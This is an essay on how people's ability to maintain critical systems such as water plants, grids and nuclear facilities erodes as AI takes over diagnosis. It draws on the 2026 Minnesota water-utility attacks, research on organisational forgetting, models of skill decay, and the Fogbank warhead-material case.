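# Detecting the slow loss of human capacity to maintain critical systems

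## What it takes to keep a critical system in repair

Maintenance capacity is what a group of people can diagnose, repair and restore in a given system, with the tools, parts and records they have. Power grids, water plants, nuclear reactors and the software that runs them all depend on it. The capacity can shrink for years while the system works well, because people get little practice at repairing a plant that seldom breaks down. Psychologists who study industrial work described the problem in the early 1980s, and it has grown more pressing as operators hand diagnosis and planning to AI. Much of the difficulty is in measurement. Someone has to notice the loss while there is still time to rebuild, and that requires a clear idea of what the capacity includes.

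### A repair in Braham, Minnesota

On 27 July 2026 a water plant operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the water tower needed filling and the well was not running. Hackers had broken into the control system and switched off the well, in a coordinated attack on more than 30 water systems in the state. "There was power — but there was no controls," the mayor, Nate George, told MPR News. The city asked residents to save water. Its staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. McLaughlin (2026), in the NPR report *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, says workers took manual control of the pump and puts the time at a couple of hours.

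That short repair drew on nearly every part of maintenance capacity, including people, and Braham has very few. University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that the public works department has two people, so losing one would halve it. After the attack, the city took the plant off the internet, so anyone who wants to change the treatment must now be in the building.

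It also needed tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions do not fully capture and that people gain by doing the work and pass on by working together. Another attack that year shows how much easier an emergency is when the staff have kept up this knowledge. On 14 March 2026, ransomware disabled the system that collects gauge readings at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, and the staff worked by manual procedures for about 16 hours. They usually read the gauges by hand anyway, according to StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack*, so the emergency meant doing a familiar job more often.

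The repairs also drew on records, spare parts and time. Braham's staff had a backup of the control software, without which they would have had to work out the settings from scratch. Minot's staff had an old server to use as a spare while they prepared a new one. Braham had time for repairs because its tower usually holds two days of drinking water. Fortune (2026) reports that for a while the tower was the city's only supply.

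Some of the capacity lies outside the city. A former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the small industrial computers that open valves and dose chemicals cannot be updated on demand, because the manufacturer has to certify the fix and the plant may have to stop while someone installs it. Sometimes no fix exists, so a utility with excellent technicians can still be unable to repair a controller that its maker no longer supports.

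The remaining part is the training pipeline, the recruits and trainees who will qualify in later years. Nothing in those 90 minutes depended on it, so a successful repair is not evidence that the pipeline is in good order. Bonnie Keeler, who directs the Minnesota center, says many cities have an ageing workforce and must compete for engineering talent. George said one more employee would strain Braham's budget.

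These parts are poor substitutes for one another. A backup is useless to someone who does not know how to load it, and a skilled technician without the right spare part can diagnose a failed pump but not repair it. Measuring only one of them, such as headcount, therefore tends to overstate what the group can do.

Other Minnesota cities fared similarly. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, and sent crews to check its sites in person. The City of Maple Plain (2026) kept its water running on contingency procedures. The attacks were in effect a test of unaided performance, meaning how well people do a task when the automation that normally helps is off. The result was reassuring, but the test was mild. It was short, and the attack in Braham did no damage to the physical plant, so nobody there had to replace equipment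 such as a burnt-out motor.

### Operating, repairing, rebuilding, designing

Running the Braham plant by hand is a different ability from diagnosing and repairing a stopped pump. Rebuilding the plant after a fire or flood would take a third ability, which includes knowing how the pieces fit together and in what order to commission them. Designing a replacement takes people who know why the plant was designed as it is, including which alternatives earlier engineers tried and dropped.

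People get very different amounts of practice at operating, repairing, rebuilding and designing a system. In a plant with little automation, the staff operate it every day and repair something most months. They may rebuild a major part once in a career, and the original designers may have left before the plant opened. Without effort to preserve them, these abilities tend to be lost in reverse order, with design going long before operation. For example, the United States kept nuclear warheads in service for years after it had lost the ability to make one of their materials, code-named Fogbank. Automation disrupts this order by removing daily practice at operating, which used to be the ability least likely to be lost. How fast each ability fades depends on the task and on how much practice remains.

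The four abilities are also found at different levels, from the town to the country, so a measure taken at one level will miss a loss at another. A small city has probably never been able to design a treatment plant. It hired an engineering firm to do that, and it hires out much of the repair as well. The city can therefore look well staffed for operation while the region or country is running out of people who could rebuild the plant.

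### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of how automation erodes these abilities. It deals mainly with process industries, where operators control continuous flows of material or energy. Bainbridge observed that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The remaining operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not think how to automate. They must also watch the automatic system and take over or call for help when it fails.

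Taking over a process requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. The fine timing behind this difference deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner.

Keeping a critical system in repair also requires diagnosis. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often. They learn to diagnose faults by acting on the plant and seeing what follows, and they retain little from a classroom course without practical exercises. An operator in control also keeps track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn its current state. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that knowledge, even though the plant is already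 behaving abnormally and the job demands more skill than usual.

Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Because a plant in its first decade of automation still has former manual operators, its record in that decade is a poor guide to the next.

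Bainbridge raised this last point as a concern, with no measurements of the second generation. The paper cites studies comparing experienced with inexperienced operators, but the claim that the skill would not be passed on is an inference from how people acquire it. The inference is plausible, but it gives no estimate of how long the old skill lasts, which anyone trying to set an alarm would want to know.

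She suggested modest remedies, such as having operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, so the operator has to fill the gaps. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. But the less often a plant fails, the harder it is to justify spending money on training.

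Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, found about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's original paper. In *Ironies of Automation*, his 2017 tribute to it, he judged that the problems it described remained unresolved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, software that works through many steps without a person directing each one. It adds that users may never develop the foundational skills of a task they learn with an agent's help. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from writing and programming. Bainbridge's account of diagnosis makes it more likely that a pump technician would lose skill in the same way, but doesn't settle the question.

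### What AI does in maintenance at the end of 2026

Maintenance involves finding faults, planning the work and making physical repairs or, for software, changing code. AI is now used for all of these except physical repairs.

In diagnosis, the best-documented case is the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden, run by the utility Vattenfall. Inspectors look for cracks where metal tubes pass through the reactor's steel lid. A probe collects ultrasonic data, and an analyst goes through the equivalent of four miles of it for each reactor, searching for perhaps a quarter of an inch that looks wrong. In 2025 Vattenfall had an AI model screen all the data before the analysts saw it. *From Hours to Minutes* (EPRI Journal, 2025), published by the research institute that developed the model, reports that in field trials the model flagged about 3 percent of the data, or roughly an eighth of a mile out of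 the four.

The analysts did not trust the AI model at first and rechecked everything. Within several days they were confident that it missed nothing, and the utility used it from the start of the second outage. There was some basis for that confidence, because the model had found every known flaw in a blind qualification test. The analysts then took their own part of the test, and "Everybody who took the test ended up passing with the AI," an EPRI manager said. This is a good result for analysts working with the software, but the article gives no figure for how well the same analysts would now do without it.

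There are good reasons for the arrangement. Analysts tire, they work around the clock during an outage, and the software leaves the difficult judgements to them. Qualified people are also hard to find. PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, warned of a possible shortage of certified analysts in slides prepared for work sponsored by the American nuclear regulator. But by making a shortage easier to live with, the software also weakens the pressure to train replacements.

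Outage planning has changed as quickly. The California grid operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day to take generators or transmission lines out of service. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Latitude Media reported that in July 2025 the operator's staff were still testing AI agents for this work one at a time. By mid-2026 the agents were in production and analysed more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), written by an executive of the company that built them. Human reviewers still make the final decisions.

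American nuclear plants use AI to prepare work. Since June 2025, an agent at Southern Nuclear has searched past operating experience for people who are assembling work packages or troubleshooting equipment, according to the company's article *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025). NIVA, an industry-wide assistant, followed in 2026. Its tools search documents and operating experience, and a troubleshooting assistant is due for a pilot later in the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. EPRI (2026), which leads development of the troubleshooting module, lists it as "AI-assisted problem diagnosis and resolution".

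The US tax agency is counting on AI to work through old code while the people who might check the result are leaving. It is trying to modernise the old software behind its master file of individual taxpayers, which touches hundreds of other applications. An employee told Government Executive (2026) in April, "They are shoving AI at us," and added that staff did not yet have the right tools. FedScoop reported from an inspector general's review that the agency had lost 42 percent of its IT staff in a year, with 2,497 people leaving and 1,143 moving to another part of the agency. Job cuts and reassignments caused that loss, so it isn't evidence that AI erodes skill. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency had no plan to address its gaps in AI skills.

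In all these cases people still do the physical work, such as driving to the lift station. A utility can therefore keep all its technicians, busy and competent at this work, while fewer of them ever work out for themselves what is wrong. Headcount and hours worked would not show the change.

Operators may not know how far it has gone, either. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, finds that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than assurance practices are maturing. It describes "shadow AI", the unapproved or undocumented use of such tools, which could include troubleshooting. If an employer does not know that staff are asking a chatbot to diagnose faults, it cannot tell that they have stopped diagnosing faults themselves.

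### A loss that no one decides on and no one reports

We know the size of the tax agency's losses because someone decided on the cuts and an inspector general counted the result. Loss through disuse involves no such decision or count. A city leaves a post empty for a year because state aid is flat. A utility signs a service contract, and its own staff stop opening the equipment cabinet. Analysts find that a model misses nothing, so they stop checking it. Each choice is defensible at the time, and none is a decision to give up the ability to repair the system.

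The expectation of automation can also erode human skill before any machine arrives. Once a task looks likely to be automated, firms and individuals have less reason to develop human skill in it, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls anticipatory disinvestment. A young electrician who expects software to take over fault-finding may choose another speciality, so the number of people training in fault-finding can fall years before it is automated.

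A slow loss of skill is hard to notice because people compare this year with last year. A department that loses a little skill each year never has an obviously bad year, and the colleagues who remember how things were are the ones retiring. The attack on Braham, by contrast, set off a statewide response, an FBI investigation and a federal webinar for water utilities. If one of the city's two public works employees had retired that week without a trained successor, the city would have lost more of its capacity than it lost to the hackers, but there would have been no such response. A slow loss does leave time to act if someone is measuring it.

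Kulveit and colleagues write that "we need to be able to detect and quantify" the gradual loss of human influence over whole societies as AI replaces human labour and judgement. For the economy, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. For culture, they suggest tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They also want similar metrics for research and education, and early warning indicators for feedback loops between the domains.

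Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that an economy built around AI would fail to maintain infrastructure that people need, but they propose no measure of whether people could still maintain it themselves. This is a pity, because it may be one of the easier things to measure. They concede that many of the systems they care about have no external reference point for judging how far they have drifted. A water plant does have one, because its managers can switch off the controls on a quiet day, with the tower full, and see whether the staff can get the water flowing again.

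## How maintenance capacity shrinks, and how fast

The managers of a water plant can find out on a quiet day what their staff can still do by hand. To judge what the staff will be able to do in ten years, they also need to know how fast that ability drains away and how fast new people replace it. An accounting rule connects the two:

*capacity next year = retention rate × capacity this year + newly qualified people*

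The retention rate is the share of existing capacity that remains after a year if nobody adds to it. Suppose a utility has 40 people who can restore its plant by hand and loses 10 percent of that ability each year. Its retention rate is 0.9. After a year it has the equivalent of 36 people, and four newly qualified people would bring it back to 40.

Under this rule, capacity eventually settles at the number of newcomers a year divided by the yearly rate of loss. With four newcomers a year and a 10 percent loss, that is 40 people. If only one person joined each year, the same utility would drift towards 10 people whatever number it began with, though a larger initial staff would take longer to shrink to that level.

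### Routes of loss

Retirements and resignations are the easiest losses to see because they appear in payroll records, but one departure can leave several people learning new jobs. At Lockheed's aircraft plants in California, a union contract required the company to fill openings from its own ranks where possible. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) reports that a single opening could affect as many as ten positions, and that the company had to retrain the people who moved. A utility that promotes from within would see a shorter series of moves. When the senior electrician retires, the deputy takes that post and someone else has to learn the deputy's job.

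Staff who stay can also lose ability. Bainbridge explained why skill in diagnosis and manual control fades without practice. In the accounting rule, this loss lowers the retention rate just as a resignation does, but it doesn't appear in payroll records, so a utility that estimates its retention rate from staff turnover will overestimate it.

A fall in recruitment reduces capacity only after a delay, because recruits add nothing to capacity until they can do the work alone. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, uses an economic model to explain why firms may train too few people. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Experts need several novices for the routine work, and a novice who works beside an expert absorbs the expert's tacit knowledge and has the same skill in the next period. Training is therefore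 a by-product of routine work. Novices cannot easily borrow to pay for it, because nobody can verify tacit knowledge and no lender can seize a person's skill. A firm that automates the routine work saves the novices' wages, while much of the loss falls on a later generation. As *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues, expertise "depends on a previous generation willing to remain slower for a while."

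Tools, parts and suppliers tend to disappear in steps. If the only workshop that rewinds a certain motor closes, a repair that was routine last year becomes impossible for everyone at once. A rule that counts qualified people would miss this loss, because the count would not change. Moving equipment can also be disruptive. Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice, and Benkard reports that the move during a production run was "disastrous" for the programme, while the move between runs had little effect.

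Equipment is also of little use without the know-how to run it. kingcnut's essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* recounts how Moses Brown, an early New England textile manufacturer, acquired a spinning machine modelled on an English one. Brown could not get it to work properly until Samuel Slater, who had operated such machines in England, came over and fixed it.

### Twelve years at a forty-person utility

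Suppose training at the same 40-person utility takes four years. AI diagnosis arrives, the managers see less need for trainees, and from year 1 they recruit one person a year instead of four. The count stays at 40 through year 4, because the people who qualify in those years joined before the cut. The first one-person class qualifies in year 5, and the count falls to 0.9 × 40 + 1 = 37.0.

| Year | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
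|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 40 | 37.0 | 34.3 | 31.9 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 24.3 | 22.9 |
| Capacity if disuse takes a further 5% a year | 35.3 | 31.2 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 22.1 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 15.0 |

Recruitment fell by three-quarters in year 1, but headcount didn't start to fall until four years later. A utility that raises an alarm only when headcount falls is therefore four years late. Headcount then falls by three people in the first year of the decline, and more slowly after that because fewer people are left to leave. The fractions are averages. A real utility of this size might lose two people in one year and six in the next by chance, so even the drop to 37 could be mistaken for bad luck.

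The lower row of the table also accounts for disuse, assuming that from the end of year 1 the people who stay lose 5 percent of their skill each year because the AI does most of the diagnosis. Capacity, counted in people at full skill, would be about 35 in year 4, with 40 people still on the payroll. By year 12 the headcount would overstate capacity by about half.

The 5 percent rate of loss is invented. Counting qualified people tracks a utility's capacity fairly well if the true rate is near zero, but is badly misleading if the rate is 5 percent or more. Most evidence on real rates of loss comes from organisations that build things.

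### Ships, aircraft and ambulances

A firm normally needs less labour to build each ship or aircraft as it builds more of them, which economists call a learning curve. If the labour per unit rises again after a slack period, the firm may have lost some of its experience. Economists call this loss organizational forgetting and estimate it with an equation of the same form as the accounting rule. A firm's experience this month is a fixed fraction of last month's experience, plus the units it built last month.

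*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) applied the method to American shipyards of the Second World War and found very fast forgetting. A 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut, puts the paper's estimate at 15 to 25 percent a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have 3 to 14 percent of its experience left after a year.

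In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) rebuilt the data from primary sources in the US National Archives and controlled for changes in the mix of ships. The resulting rates of forgetting were much smaller than those reported earlier and "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 percent a month, which would leave 48 to 69 percent of the original knowledge after a year. That range is hard to reconcile with a rate of zero, but either would mean the original estimate was far too high.

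Benkard found strong forgetting in the production of the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. He analysed Lockheed's records of labour hours for 238 of the 250 aircraft. Output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect than in a steady military programme. Labour hours per aircraft fell until number 112, built in the fifth year, which took about a sixth of the labour of the first. They then rose, and were still rising as output recovered in the late 1970s.

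An ordinary learning curve cannot explain the rise. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, the curve fitted both the fall and the rise, with 96 percent of experience retained each month. At that rate, 61 percent remains after twelve months.

A 39 percent loss of experience reduces what a firm can do by less than 39 percent. In Benkard's estimates, labour hours vary with experience raised to the power of about −0.63, so a year without production would raise the hours needed for each aircraft by about 36 percent. Lockheed could still have built the aircraft, at a higher cost. A utility that lost experience might likewise take longer to make repairs, or it might have nobody who could make them at all, which would be worse.

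In Benkard's equation, a firm's experience also depends mainly on its recent production. A line that builds 20 aircraft a year would eventually have the experience of building about 42 aircraft, even if it had built hundreds. Halving its output would eventually halve its experience. For a maintenance crew, each fault it diagnoses and repairs itself is the equivalent of an aircraft built. If AI takes over most of the diagnoses, the crew's experience should shrink by the same logic, even if nobody leaves.

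Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) dispute the L-1011 result in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*. They argue that earlier work overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations do at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner for its maker, McDonnell Douglas. With Kleiner, they looked at costs around strikes, when assembly workers get no practice and managers and supervisors take their places on the line. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal, which suggests that the organisation kept most of its knowledge.

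They then built a cost model of the MD-80 that included parts shortages, strikes and the demand for spare parts from airlines with grounded aircraft. The model matched actual costs closely without including organizational forgetting. In the L-1011 data, forgetting still had an effect, but a much smaller one than Benkard had found. Their L-1011 estimate relied on a stand-in for Lockheed's parts shortages, which they had no record of. Benkard had already tested for an effect of the 1977 strike and found almost none, so the disagreement is largely about how much the shortages mattered.

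Both studies treat the firm as a whole, but *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) could separate people who left from those who stayed, because its data identified the paramedic on every call. It used records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005, and measured performance from 2001 on by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital. An ambulance company kept about 70 percent of its experience from one quarter to the next, so about a quarter of it remained after a year.

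About 62 percent of this loss came from turnover and 38 percent from fading skill. Among paramedics who stayed, 23 percent of accumulated experience faded each quarter. When paramedics left, the company lost about 63 percent of the value of their experience per quarter. The effect on patients was milder, as a 50 percent increase in a paramedic's experience shortened a run by roughly 40 seconds, and the average run took 36 minutes.

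At the other extreme, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge" across seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm.

| Setting | Study | Experience left after a year with nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime shipyards | Argote and colleagues | 3–14% |
| Wartime shipyards, new data | Thompson | Possibly all; 48–69% on Hidalgo's figures |
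| L-1011 airliner | Benkard | 61% |
| L-1011 and MD-80 airliners | Kleiner and colleagues | Most of it; no yearly rate |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 24% |
| Architectural engineering firm | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* | Nearly all |

Turnover probably explains part of this spread. Benkard observed that the industries in which researchers had documented forgetting by 2000 were labour-intensive, depended on what individual workers learned, and had fairly high turnover. The type of work also matters, because a paramedic at a roadside has to act from memory, while an engineer designing a building can look things up.

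David and Brachet argue that poor records worsen both kinds of loss, because experienced staff have nothing to refresh their memories and newcomers have no store of knowledge to draw on. An architectural engineering firm automatically leaves a record of its past work because its products are drawings and calculations. Some of the spread in the estimates may also come from differences in method. A parts shortage or a change in the product can look like forgetting, and estimates of forgetting fell when Thompson and Kleiner's group accounted for such factors.

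A utility has drawings and logs, like the engineering firm. But restoring a plant by hand in an emergency is urgent, like the paramedic's work, and much rarer. A utility would therefore probably lose its staff's ability to act quickly before it lost the knowledge they can look up. None of these studies measured a utility, though, so estimating its rate of loss from aircraft or ambulances would be a guess.

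### What disuse does to a person's skill

The best-known summary of how individuals lose skill is *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998), a meta-analysis of 189 data points from 53 articles on people who had learned a task and then gone without practice. It expresses the loss in standard deviations, which allows comparison between tasks with different scoring.

Skill loss was 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year of disuse. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after such a gap would score lower than about 92 percent of people did before it.

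Skills decayed less for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, less for real-life tasks than for artificial ones, and less for tasks that depend on speed than for those that depend on accuracy. The difference between physical and cognitive tasks is the worrying one for maintenance, because AI is taking over diagnosis, which is a cognitive task. Utilities are thus giving up practice in the skill that probably fades faster.

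The literature is less clear on speed. David and Brachet cite earlier research in which speed faded more readily than accuracy, and other work in which people forgot fixed sequences of steps fastest. A manual restart is largely a fixed sequence, which is a good reason to write it down and rehearse it. David and Brachet also found that a run took about one second longer, on average, for each additional day since the paramedic's last injured patient.

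*Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) studied forgetting in the laboratory. Thirty-five paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus, then returned up to 114 days later to do it again. Among the 31 who produced usable data, the amount learned before the break and the length of the break together explained 71 percent of the variation in time lost to forgetting.

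These figures apply only roughly to a utility's staff. An operator with twenty years on the job has far more practice than a volunteer who trained for eight hours, and should forget more slowly. An operator who works with AI also still sees the plant every day, unlike someone who has not touched a task for a year. The meta-analysis therefore probably overstates how much skill an experienced technician loses in a year of relying on AI for diagnosis. It may be a better guide to rare tasks, such as restarting the plant without its control system, which the technician may not have practised for years.

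### When good advice weakens learning

Accurate AI advice can also reduce how much people learn by making learning seem less worth the effort. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which such advice helps each person at first but can eventually destroy shared knowledge.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the case. In maintenance, these would be knowing how pumps of a certain type fail and knowing how this pump has behaved recently. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. People who make an effort to learn gain both at once, as a technician who traces a fault in one pump also learns about pumps in general. They make the effort to handle their own case, because each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to motivate them, even though the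 whole community draws on the total. In the basic version of the model, the AI advises only on the case.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so the stock of it obeys a rule much like the one for maintenance capacity:

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²

Here X is the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate the true state of the world. E is the community's total effort to learn, and each unit of effort adds λ to the stock. Σ² measures how much the world shifts from one period to the next, and these shifts reduce the stock.

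When the AI's advice improves, people get most of what they need to know about their own case from it, so they put less effort into learning. The stock of general knowledge then falls, which makes knowledge of the case less useful and gives people even less reason to learn.

How far this spiral goes depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level, but above 4 it can fall to zero.

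The threshold of 4 comes from how effort changes when the stock X is nearly exhausted. Keeping X from shrinking then takes effort proportional to X², while people choose effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as X shrinks, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed to maintain X.

Even then, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it, provided the AI is not too accurate. The more accurate the AI's advice, the more knowledge the community needs at the start. Above a critical accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero however much the community starts with, and people cannot use the excellent advice they get about their own cases.

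An elasticity of 4 is high. A 10 percent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that institutions can make effort less elastic by requiring a baseline, as medicine does with its minimum years of training. A practice floor, which requires people to do a minimum amount of the work themselves to stay qualified, should have the same effect on technicians. It would take empirical evidence, beyond the model, to know whether technicians without such a rule would cut their effort this sharply.

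Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is alike. Each cohort lives for one period and learns only for its own purposes, so generations never overlap and nobody is responsible for preserving knowledge. Robbins argues that the model lacks senior specialists, and compares them to the grandmothers who, in some accounts of human evolution, continued to provide for the young after their childbearing years. These specialists would keep producing general knowledge after novices had stopped, and this steady inflow would prevent the stock from reaching zero. Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar result in their own extension, where AI-generated data preserves some general knowledge after human effort has ceased.

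Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the objection is less reassuring for maintenance, because the specialists retire too. Ide's model includes overlapping generations, and automation still breaks the transfer of skill by removing the routine work that brings novices and experts together. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a workforce of seniors at full skill and juniors who learn by practice. AI can do much of the documented work but does less well on the tacit part, where good results also require skill that only the seniors have. A utility in that position could run well until its seniors left. Overlapping generations can therefore delay the loss, perhaps by decades, and hide it in the meantime.

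Average skill may also be a poor guide to where a workforce is heading. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who do a task with AI or with their own skill and tend to copy more successful peers. In the model, two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on how expertise is divided between users and non-users. A temporary boost to AI's benefits, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population relying on AI after the boost ends. If the model holds for utilities, an early warning system would have to record who has the skill as well as how much there is.

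### The erosion rate that nobody has measured

The models give little information about speed. A period in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues has no fixed length in years, so a utility cannot use the model to estimate whether a collapse would take five years or fifty.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides how engaged to keep a worker in a task that AI can also do. The worker's engagement is *h*, from 0 to 1, and the chance that the AI fails is π. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, skill erodes in proportion to γ(1 − *h*)(1 − π), so it erodes fastest when the firm leaves the task to an AI that rarely fails. Skill grows in proportion to φ*h*π(1 − π), because this version of the model assumes that people learn by being engaged when the AI sometimes fails. The parameters γ and φ scale the rates of loss and learning. The paper also considers versions in which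 people learn without failures.

Setting the two expressions equal gives the engagement at which skill holds steady, *h* = γ/(γ + φπ). If erosion and learning are equally fast (γ = φ) and the AI fails one time in ten, the worker has to be engaged 91 percent of the time. If learning is ten times as fast as erosion, 50 percent is enough. As the AI becomes more reliable, the required engagement rises in both cases. The theory requires only that γ and φ be greater than zero, so it doesn't determine which case is closer to the truth.

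The measured rates come from shipyards in the 1940s, a 1970s airliner, ambulance crews around 2000, and volunteers who spent a few hours with a laboratory apparatus. In these cases people left, stopped doing the work or did less of it. A technician with an AI diagnostic tool still works every day, but differently, and the models require an estimate of yearly skill loss under those conditions. Estimating it would take repeated tests of the same people's unaided performance over several years.

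For the forty-person utility, the uncertainty about how fast skills fade is large enough to change any plan. In year 12, the utility would have the capacity of about 21 fully skilled people if disuse erodes 1 percent of skill a year, but only about 10 if it erodes 10 percent.

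## Capacities that were lost: warhead material, submarines and reactors

Nobody has measured how fast a utility's skills fade, but official investigators have recorded how some organisations lost an ability outright and had to rebuild it. The best-documented losses concern a material for American nuclear warheads, Britain's nuclear submarines and a French reactor. In each case, people learned how much they had lost only when they tried to do the work again. The US Navy, by contrast, saw a gap coming in its submarine design work and acted before the designers had left.

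### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. After the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, it gave up designing new warheads and began refurbishing old ones to last another 20 to 30 years. One of these was the W76, which the Navy's submarines carry on Trident missiles. Refurbishing it required new Fogbank, which the United States could no longer make, so it had lost part of its capacity to maintain an existing weapon.

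| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1980s | Y-12 makes Fogbank and keeps few records of the process |
| 1990s | Production ends, and the government dismantles everything except a small pilot plant for test quantities |
| By 2000 | Almost all the staff who know how to make Fogbank have retired or left |
| 2000 | The W76 programme begins, with Fogbank among its highest risks |
| March 2005 | Target date for opening a new plant, which starts about a year late |
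| March 2007 | The final batches turn out to have problems |
| 2008 | Y-12 makes usable Fogbank from the spring; the first refurbished warhead follows in September, a year late |

The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), overspent by $69 million, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). It spent $22 million of that on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Texas plant that assembles the warheads on standby. The standby spending included keeping up technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

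NNSA recognised from the start, in 2000, that it lacked the knowledge, experts and facilities to make Fogbank. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make, but it did none of these properly.

The schedule for the new plant had no slack, although Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff, and disagreed with NNSA about the safety rules. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction. When the plant missed its opening date, the manager took the matter to headquarters, which did not resolve it. The delay used up half of the time set aside for relearning.

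NNSA ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 and then moved the money to other warheads. From 2004 it paid for some further work, which showed that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product. NNSA had dropped the substitute for Fogbank at the outset because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave in the same way. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had made it before. Its own review of an earlier refurbishment had listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

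The warning therefore came seven years before the bad batches, which is more notice than most monitoring could be expected to give. But nobody had to act when the pilot plant stopped or the opening date slipped.

Better records from the 1980s might not have been enough either. Engineers traced the failures to an impurity that a later production step depended on. The old purification process had left some of it in the material, and the new methods removed more of it, which made the product worse. The original team had run into similar failures, but no document mentioned the impurity's role and nobody controlled the amount. After finding the cause, the engineers worked out how much the material needed and added it deliberately. Interviews with the retired experts would probably not have revealed the impurity's role, because the experts did not know about it themselves.

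A list of the people who had made Fogbank, with the year each expected to retire, would have shown in the mid-1990s that the last of them were about to leave. It would have cost almost nothing, but NNSA would have learned little from it that it did not know by 2000. A log of test batches would have been more useful. The pilot plant was still there, so staff could have made a small batch every year or two with current ingredients and methods, and recorded whether it passed. The change in purification might then have shown up as one failed batch, with years left to find the cause.

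NNSA denies that it forgot anything. In August 2009 it published a list of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*. The agency attributed the trouble to the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex production line from nothing, and described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old. It conceded that retirements had made the job harder. Eight months earlier it had told GAO that it generally agreed with the audit.

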